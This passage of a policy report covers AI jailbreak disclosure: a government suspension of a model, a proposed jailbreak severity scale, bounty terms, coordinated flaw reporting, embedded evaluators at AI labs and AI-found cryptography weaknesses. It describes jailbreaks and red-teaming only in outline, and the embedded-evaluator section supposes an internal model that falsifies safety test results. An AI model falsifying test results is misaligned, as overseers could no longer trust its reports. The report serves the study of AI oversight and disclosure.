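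The order could also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. If a researcher's report can shut down a product the researcher's employer sells, the employer may prefer not to pass it on. A developer may avoid looking for weaknesses that could lead officials to suspend access to its model for three weeks. But the threat of an order also gives developers a reason to fix reported problems quickly, and Anthropic responded to this order by making it easier to report jailbreaks. There is no good evidence yet on whether other companies have become more reluctant to look for jailbreaks or report them.

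On the public evidence, a pause of a day or two while experts compared Fable 5 with other models would have been reasonable, and Anthropic could have offered one. A suspension of nearly three weeks is much harder to justify. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Rival models

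The government did not use export controls against GPT-5.5, whose safeguards were also weak. CNAS reports that in April the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing, which sounds worse than the narrow technique in the Amazon report.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set. This reasoning has some logic, since a jailbreak is more dangerous when the model is more capable. But it would justify the order only if the jailbreak had unlocked some of Fable 5's extra ability, and Anthropic's tests indicate that it had not.

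The official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would also have to go through the administration. According to Axios, OpenAI's next model went through government reviews, which the company called unsustainable. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer that, at the government's request, released its new models on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Rivals therefore faced some control, but it came before release, and delaying a release harms customers less than suddenly shutting down a model they already use.

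Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. The Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk, and senior officials had clashed with its leaders over surveillance and autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that these disputes influenced the order, but the suspicion that they did is hard to dispel because the order gives no reasons and applies to only one company.

Equal treatment would require testing all the leading models in the same way, which the research group FAR.AI began to do in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. But even with a consistent policy, the US could not have withdrawn an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

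### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

There was no standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, so Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft, which Anthropic published in early July, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

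The grade depends on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. It gets the top score of 4 if the model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
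- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It is highest for a published technique, and zero for one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential.

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak could be combined with others, or if no fix is likely soon.

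Suppose a researcher discovers a way to make a model write exploits for one family of office routers. No public tool can write these exploits. Half of them fail, but they still save an experienced attacker several days. The technique works on dozens of flaws in these routers but on no other equipment, and each exploit takes about an hour of skilled prompting. The researcher spent three weeks finding the technique and has told only the developer.

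| Criterion | Facts of the invented case | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Helps experts do what public tools cannot, but unreliably | Fairly high |
| Breadth | Many flaws, one family of equipment | Moderate |
| Ease of weaponization | An hour of skilled work for each exploit | Fairly low |
| Discoverability | Three weeks of specialist work, kept confidential | Low |

A medium grade, CJS-2, seems about right for this jailbreak. If somebody posts the technique online, its discoverability rises to the maximum and the grade might rise to high. If the developer also has no prospect of a fix, reviewers could raise it further. But if a free model that can write the same exploits becomes available, the capability gain falls to zero and the grade drops to CJS-0, however many people know about the jailbreak.

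Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools is sensible when a developer is deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It is less suitable for judging the danger to the public because, as with marginal risk, several jailbreaks that each count as minor can add up to a large danger.

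The Amazon finding would probably have scored zero under this framework, given Anthropic's tests. Anthropic wrote the framework after the event and had an obvious interest in the result, though that doesn't make the framework wrong. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and suggests moving the work to an independent standards body such as OWASP, a security nonprofit. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's competing scale, so he isn't neutral either.

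Resilient Cyber also argues that Anthropic's proposal shares a weakness with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which it is modelled. CVSS scores give little information about whether attackers are using a flaw or what it exposes in a particular organisation, and the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on them. Similarly, the proposal's four criteria don't measure how much more a jailbreak matters in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

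The draft says even less about what should follow from a grade. Anthropic promises to begin temporary protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but the draft doesn't say at what level a developer should withdraw a model. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and choose a response to match the danger, from fixing the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. This would have addressed the main failure in June, when the government acted before it had publicly established how serious the jailbreak was.

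In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own common rating scale, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### A way to report cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that handles security reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programme's terms as markedly more open than usual. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

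The programme pays nothing, which gives researchers less reason to spend weeks on a difficult jailbreak. It also doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, for which Anthropic has a more restrictive channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between the two reflects outside pressure after the Fable 5 order more than the severity of the risks.

Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one should expect officials to hear of it. The researcher cannot know whether the report will lead to a better classifier or another shutdown until the government says how it will respond to each level of severity.

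## What outside testers may report and publish

A researcher who finds a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 has somewhere to send it and may write about it later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that, for most other models and dangers, a researcher either has nowhere suitable to send a jailbreak or must promise silence before sending it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks on his own, so both know these channels from experience and stand to gain if the channels improve.

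Developers need such reports because jailbreaks are plentiful. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up.

### Where a report can go

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only approved participants who sign a non-disclosure agreement can take part. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) left jailbreaks out of their programmes for reporting security flaws. Those programmes cover more traditional problems, such as a way into another user's account.

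In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, at the address its bounty programme gives for model problems. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got an automated reply and heard nothing more. The company may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him, but he had no way to find out who had read his report. Ten months later he described the episode publicly, saying what the model had produced but not how he had made it do so. His account put some pressure on the company without helping attackers, but it came very late for a danger of that kind.

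Google said it left jailbreaks out because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which made a disclosure programme the wrong tool. It relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in the user's country. Neither option lets a researcher describe the method behind a jailbreak or guarantees a response.

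They also dispute Google's premise, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experiment with quickly retraining its classifiers supports this. Google is right that nobody knows how to prevent jailbreaks in general, but a developer can often stop a particular one within days, provided somebody reports it. Even if every repair took a year, that would only be a reason for a longer embargo, as it was with Spectre and Meltdown.

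### Silence after the fix

Unlike coordinated disclosure, the bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks set no point after which the finder may publish. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Some secrecy is necessary, because a working jailbreak might give a terrorist the same chemical instructions it gave the tester, and a signed contract is a more reliable safeguard than a stranger's goodwill. Secrecy is sometimes still needed after the fix, because the same prompt may work on another company's model. These risks justify withholding the prompts and the harmful answers, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to stop it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers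 publish those facts once the jailbreak was fixed or a reasonable period had passed, and would always let them tell governments and other affected developers.

Telling other developers is the more urgent exception. A researcher who signs one company's agreement and then finds that the jailbreak works on three other models can't be sure the agreement allows them to warn those models' developers. It protects the first company's customers but may leave the other developers' customers exposed.

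OpenAI reserves more freedom for itself when it finds the flaw. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other people's software, allows it in certain circumstances to share information with appropriate third parties without the vendor's consent. OpenAI also says it will generally stay out of bug bounty programmes. The two rules can differ because a chemical-weapons jailbreak is more dangerous to share than most software flaws, but an agreement that covers "communications" restricts much more than dangerous instructions.

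Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria that researchers can't see, and a developer that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks would rather not confirm a universal one. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, but its weapons programme has no public equivalent. Being well known in the field helps only a little. FAR.AI has contacts at many developers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that these companies listen to it but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. (Fear of lawsuits may be another reason for companies to say little.)

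It is hard to know how many researchers these terms drive away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, about OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks. One user interested in the subject thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments are weak evidence, but people who decline to sign can easily post their jailbreaks on social media instead, and many do. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

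### A standard report and somewhere to send it

Researchers had proposed much of the remedy before these complaints. In 2025, a group of 34 authors from 24 organisations published a three-part plan for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

In a standard flaw report, the researcher names the system, records when the tests took place, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, identifies the policies it violates, and adds tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. For a flaw in a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answer appears across relevant prompts. This is unusual in software security, where a single demonstration is normally enough. But a language model may give a dangerous answer once and refuse the next 99 times, so a screenshot alone is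 little evidence of how serious the flaw is.

Another proposal is a legal safe harbour for outside testers. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and testing for harmful answers may itself break a developer's usage policy. Under a safe harbour, the developer publishes rules for testers and promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a tester broke them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the protection should cover account bans as well as lawsuits. This matters for jailbreak testers because automated systems can't easily distinguish researchers from the suspected weapon-makers they are meant to ban.

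The last part, and the hardest to set up, is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive each report and pass it to everyone who can act on it, including developers, websites that host models, companies that build products on them, and government agencies. It would set the embargo for sensitive flaws, handle requests to extend it, and eventually inform the public. Longpre and Appel think the center is necessary because flaws often transfer between similar systems and an outsider can't tell which products contain which model.

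The earlier Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposal, published by Cattell and colleagues in 2024, focused on deciding what counts as a flaw. A developer would publish an extended description of what its model was for, a reporter could then show that the model failed to meet it, and an independent panel would settle disagreements. The panel would be most useful for complaints about bias or unreliable answers, where a developer can say that the model was never meant for the task. It would be less useful when a chatbot explains nerve agents, since nobody argues that it is meant to. Disputes over jailbreaks are mostly about severity, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's severity grade. The developer's leaders could overrule the expert, but they would have to sign the decision and count it in published statistics.

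Parts of this system now exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process for coordinating repairs, so researchers don't have to find the right inbox at each company. The tool is at an early stage and can't make a developer respond. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks and how to stop them. They can share a jailbreak only after one of them has learned of it, so the arrangement does little for a researcher whose reports go unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement.

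### One jailbreak and four models

An invented case shows what a coordination centre would change. A researcher finds a way to word requests so that models help with chemical weapons. She tests the same 50 requests on four models and gets harmful answers to 43 from developer A's model, 38 from B's, 9 from C's and 46 from an open-weight model published by D. A has a bounty programme with an NDA, B does not accept jailbreak reports, and C and D offer a general email address.

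Today she could send the jailbreak to A, get paid and stay silent while B's customers remain exposed. Or she could refuse A's agreement and write to all four, hoping somebody reads the message.

Under the proposed system, the researcher files one report, with the success rate for each model. The centre checks her identity and has a chemist confirm that the answers are dangerous. It then informs A, B, C, D, a company that has built a tutoring service on A's model, and a government agency on the same day, with the same 45-day embargo. A retrains its classifier within two weeks and lets the centre share its training examples with B and C. B finishes on day 40. C finds that its new filter also blocks school chemistry, so the centre gives it 15 more days. On day 60 the researcher publishes an account under her own name, listing which models the jailbreak affected and how long each repair took.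 The centre keeps her prompts confidential.

Telling six organisations makes a leak more likely, but it can lower the overall chance that the method gets out before B and C are safe. Suppose each organisation that learns of the method has a 2% chance of leaking it, and there is a 5% chance each month that someone else discovers it. If all six learn of it and the repairs take two months, the overall chance is about 20%. If only A learns of it and B and C remain exposed for a year, the chance is about 47%. Wide notice is safer in this example because other people can find the jailbreak anyway, as the research on simple, public techniques suggests. For a method so obscure that nobody else was likely to find it, telling fewer organisations would be safer.

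The process can't resolve the part of the case involving D's model. D can warn the companies that host the model, and they can add filters, but the jailbreak will keep working on copies that people run themselves. The prompts must therefore stay secret indefinitely. The centre could publish a warning without them, and D could use the report to make its next model more resistant.

The centre also has little power over a developer that ignores it. The usual threat of publication isn't credible here, because developers know that no responsible researcher would publish a working method for getting chemical-weapons instructions. Threatening to publish each company's repair times is weaker but believable, because the figures would embarrass slow developers and give attackers no useful information except that some model is still vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal includes such figures,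 along with developer-funded bounties. If developers also paid the centre's running costs, the slowest of them could respond to bad figures by withdrawing its money.

### Testers inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whom a developer gives access comparable to an employee's. They can examine unreleased models, training records and internal reports, and may learn of a danger long before any independent researcher could. But the developer supplies this information under an agreement that determines what the evaluator may tell anyone else.

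Before 2026, developers had most of the control over how outside testers' findings were published. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave METR, Apollo Research and other outside groups early versions of its o3 model, and reported their findings in its own documents where it considered this possible and relevant. It also said that its red teamers' results were under NDA or needed its approval before publication. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks of AI agents they used internally. METR wrote the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* itself, but the companies approved which non-public information it could include.

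In September 2026 Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same at his company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun this work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, the evaluators would see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

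Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices and can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto (Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). For a review that METR began under earlier terms, Anthropic had the right to block publication altogether, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

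A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Two of the groups have described their terms in enough detail to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
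|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Four agreed areas of study | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the developer may have removed | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Evaluator may say how removals affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

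Two of OpenAI's other conditions matter more for unfixed risks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one such model and report anything alarming to OpenAI and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will hear only about released models, but a model can be dangerous before its release, as Anthropic acknowledged in its original pause commitment.

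The other condition concerns conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo Research may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and to explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong and an evaluator shouldn't publish rumours. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer worried about a danger that managers are ignoring would have to raise it with Apollo with the managers' knowledge.

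Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The arrangement is reasonable for a first attempt, but it doesn't match what Altman had promised two months earlier. OpenAI also had some existing work to draw on, since the AI Evaluator Forum has already published a standard that Transluce intends to use to describe its working conditions.

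### What readers can learn from a redacted report

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows how important the right to remove information is. METR staff worked on the report from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so older terms may have applied to some of it.

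METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. If so, the redactions served safety as well as profit, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger the report was about. But a right to remove anything non-public is very broad, since evaluators go inside a company to see what is not public.

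The evaluators still told the public things that Anthropic had not. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The evaluators had also read the private version of the company's August report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two. This omission was important because Anthropic's safety framework uses a doubling in the speed of AI progress to mark one of its danger thresholds. The public would not have known about it if no outsider had read both versions.

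METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It attaches a statement about redactions to each of its reports. In the spring, METR wrote that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no removed information had been important to its conclusions. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had removed nothing. By comparing these statements, readers can tell that the November report is different.

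Readers can't check the reasoning. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company refused to give the committee the complete report or the missing information. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company acknowledges that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that it continues to assess. The commercial reason is a good one for keeping the evidence from competitors, but it is less convincing for legislators, who can take evidence in private.

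Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing evaluators' verdicts is not enough. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because people agree on how to measure profit, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends on judgements that other experts might reject if they saw the evidence. By that standard, METR's report is valuable but incomplete. Anthropic could let a second group of researchers see the removed evidence under an agreement, much as the team that studied DNA screening let vetted scientists apply for its restricted data.

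### When the developer has not acted

Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that a model used only inside a company sometimes falsifies safety test results. The evaluator tells the company, and three months later the company is still using the model for the same work.

Under Transluce's terms, the evaluator could take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full findings in any case. This would alert people with more authority than the original contact to the danger, but all of them belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. The evaluator could also tell the public that OpenAI's restrictions had significantly affected its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that the company was running a model with a serious, unfixed fault.

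The public seems entitled to a little more than that. The evaluator should be able to say that it found a serious risk, when it told the company, and that the risk remains. The usual argument for secrecy is weaker here than for a jailbreak, because a stranger who reads that a company's internal model falsifies test results can't use that model. The company would suffer commercially, but its customers, investors and regulators would learn something they need to know. The argument for secrecy is stronger for details of tests of a company's internal monitoring, since an intruder or a misbehaving model could use them.

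Developers can fairly ask for time to fix a problem before testers publish it, as OpenAI did in the principles for outside assessors that it issued in September (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But the period needs a fixed end. If publication has to wait for a fix, testers will stay silent longest about the problems that nobody knows how to fix. CERT/CC's default of 45 days would do as a starting point, with extensions when the developer can show progress.

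### Dependence on access

Evaluators have a practical reason to say less than they could. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has inside Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic permits. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside.

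Money is less of a problem. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, and Bot Mutiny reports a similar arrangement between METR and Anthropic. Control over access gives the developer subtler influence. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and decides whether they may see more as the work proceeds. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating the terms of that assessment while writing its first report. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it easier to spot a refusal meant as punishment.

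Longpre and Appel classify researchers under contract to a developer as second parties, and only those with no contract as third parties. Embedded evaluators are closer to second parties, even when they work unpaid. Goodfire is the clearest example, since it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, but he also relays a press report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests it is not eager to please OpenAI.

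An evaluator might argue for staying silent because a single breach of its agreement would end its access, and perhaps everyone else's, leaving the public less informed about later and worse dangers. This is a serious argument against breaking a promise over a minor finding. But there will always be a later danger to consider, so an evaluator that always accepted this argument would never speak. People still need the warning even when the evaluator's dependence on access makes it harder to give. If anything, the duty to warn is stronger for an evaluator with access, because the developer can cite its presence to reassure others.

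The best time for an evaluator to negotiate what it may disclose is before it signs. It can insist on the right to say that a severe risk remains unfixed, without giving the details, and turn down an assessment that doesn't allow this. METR and Transluce have some bargaining power because of their reputations, and Altman and Amodei had both publicly promised access before the terms were written.

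So far, access has not stopped METR from contradicting its host. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing, but in the same report it agreed that the immediate risk was low. No embedded evaluator has yet published a finding that would make a developer lose a major product. Amodei compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks, but unlike a bank, a developer can remove its evaluator after an unwelcome report.

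## Weaknesses in internet cryptography reported in secret

Nobody owns the mathematics behind encryption, so someone who finds a weakness in it has no vendor to tell, whereas a tester who finds a jailbreak can at least look for the company that trained the model. Everyone who uses the encryption has to repair it. In late 2026, two sets of such findings became public within a week of each other, in opposite ways.

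On 30 November Anthropic published in full its results on lattice cryptography, which underlies new encryption standards that organisations are still adopting. On 2 December the US government warned that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed three days later that they had found these weaknesses, but neither they nor the government has named the algorithms. The undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results. They are a reason to adopt the new standards quickly, whereas the lattice results cast some doubt on those standards.

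### How the lattice attack works

Two computers that have never communicated before must agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. They have traditionally used RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one, but NIST has prepared by standardising post-quantum methods, which rely on different problems. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures, which show who sent a message or made a piece of software.

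Both standards rely on a problem called learning with errors. Someone chooses a list of secret numbers and publishes many equations that the numbers almost satisfy, each with a small random error added. A student could solve exact equations by eliminating one unknown at a time, but here each elimination magnifies the errors until they obscure the answer. Solving the equations amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

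ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which are built from repeating blocks. The repetition makes keys shorter and calculations faster, but might give an attacker a pattern to exploit. An unreleased Claude model found a new way to exploit that pattern.

Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and to the US government before publication. According to *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems* (Shao, 2026), those cryptographers later joined the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members include people who design and people who attack cryptographic systems. The group released its verdict on the day Anthropic published.

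The main result is a method for a quantum computer. As CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, the work it requires grows roughly as *n*^(*c* log *n*), where *n* is the size of each block and *c* depends on the number of blocks. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial growth. It is much slower than exponential growth once *n* is large, but it can start from a far higher level. The formulas in this table are invented to show the effect:

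| Block size *n* | Older attack, 2^(*n*/2) steps | New attack, *n*^(20 log₂ *n*) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2880 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3920 |

The new attack is impractical at the top of the table but far better than the old one at the bottom, where *n* is larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by adding blocks, and each extra block also increases the computation Anthropic's attack needs. The attack would therefore undermine strengthening the standards by increasing *n*, a method their designers don't use.

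CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, to break the weakest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and were already infeasible. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a cryptographer at Cornell University and a member of the group, told Shao that the new attack would take "a computer much larger than the observable universe".

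Cryptographers still took the result seriously, because it contains new ideas that they are only beginning to understand. CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, but it doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break. Anthropic wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating blocks. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

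Some members of the group were judging work close to their own. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, co-led the team behind two algorithms that NIST adopted. But Anthropic had published everything, so any cryptographer who distrusts the group's estimate can redo it. This is a large advantage of full publication, which carried almost no risk because nobody has a machine that could run the attack. Because publication followed two weeks of private review, readers got the alarming result and a sober assessment of it together.

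CIRG recommended continuing to move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It advised organisations to use the strongest version of the standards they can run, combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and make each method easy to replace. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried, since a failed attack by a capable model is some evidence that a system is sound.

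### What Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found the undisclosed weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

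The companies also declined to disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The dates could help a rival estimate how capable a model must be to find the same thing, though the companies did not give that as their reason. Without the dates, outsiders can't check whether the companies reported promptly. The companies could have published a cryptographic fingerprint of each report to the government, like those Anthropic published for flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview. This would have let people confirm the timing later without revealing anything to attackers.

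Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October. This suggests the agency knew of something worrying weeks before it warned anyone publicly, although it could have asked for the pause before it knew of these particular weaknesses.

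On 2 December, NSA (2026) advised the operators of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that recent discoveries disclosed by AI companies, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant" threat. In a separate statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including the two that had found the weaknesses, endorsed the call to upgrade. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA and called it "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

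### Why nobody can patch it quickly

The weakness is in the mathematical problem that the affected programs rely on, so even a program that works as its developers intended needs a new algorithm. Both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm before either can drop the old one. An organisation also has to find every place where it uses the old algorithm, including inside products it bought from other companies.

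Hardware is even harder to update. Many devices check a digital signature before they run the software that controls them, and the method for checking it may be fixed in a chip for the device's whole life. The NSA warned that organisations that buy such equipment without post-quantum protection may later have to replace it.

Changing the algorithm also doesn't protect messages that people have already sent. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. Suppose a clinic sends patient records that should stay private for 20 years, and finishes its upgrade at the end of 2030. In 2034 an attacker obtains a practical way to break the old encryption. The upgrade protects everything the clinic sent from 2031 on, but the attacker can read whatever they recorded before then, including records from 2030 that should have stayed private until 2050. If the clinic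 had finished in mid-2027, the attacker would have been unable to read the last three and a half years of that traffic.

A broken signature method is less dangerous in this respect. A forged signature is mainly useful while someone still trusts the old method, so switching removes most of the danger. This difference fits the order of the federal deadlines, which Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, trace to an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Several other dates apply alongside them:

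| Date | Who | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | Deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2029 | Google | Date it recommended in March 2026 for completing the move |
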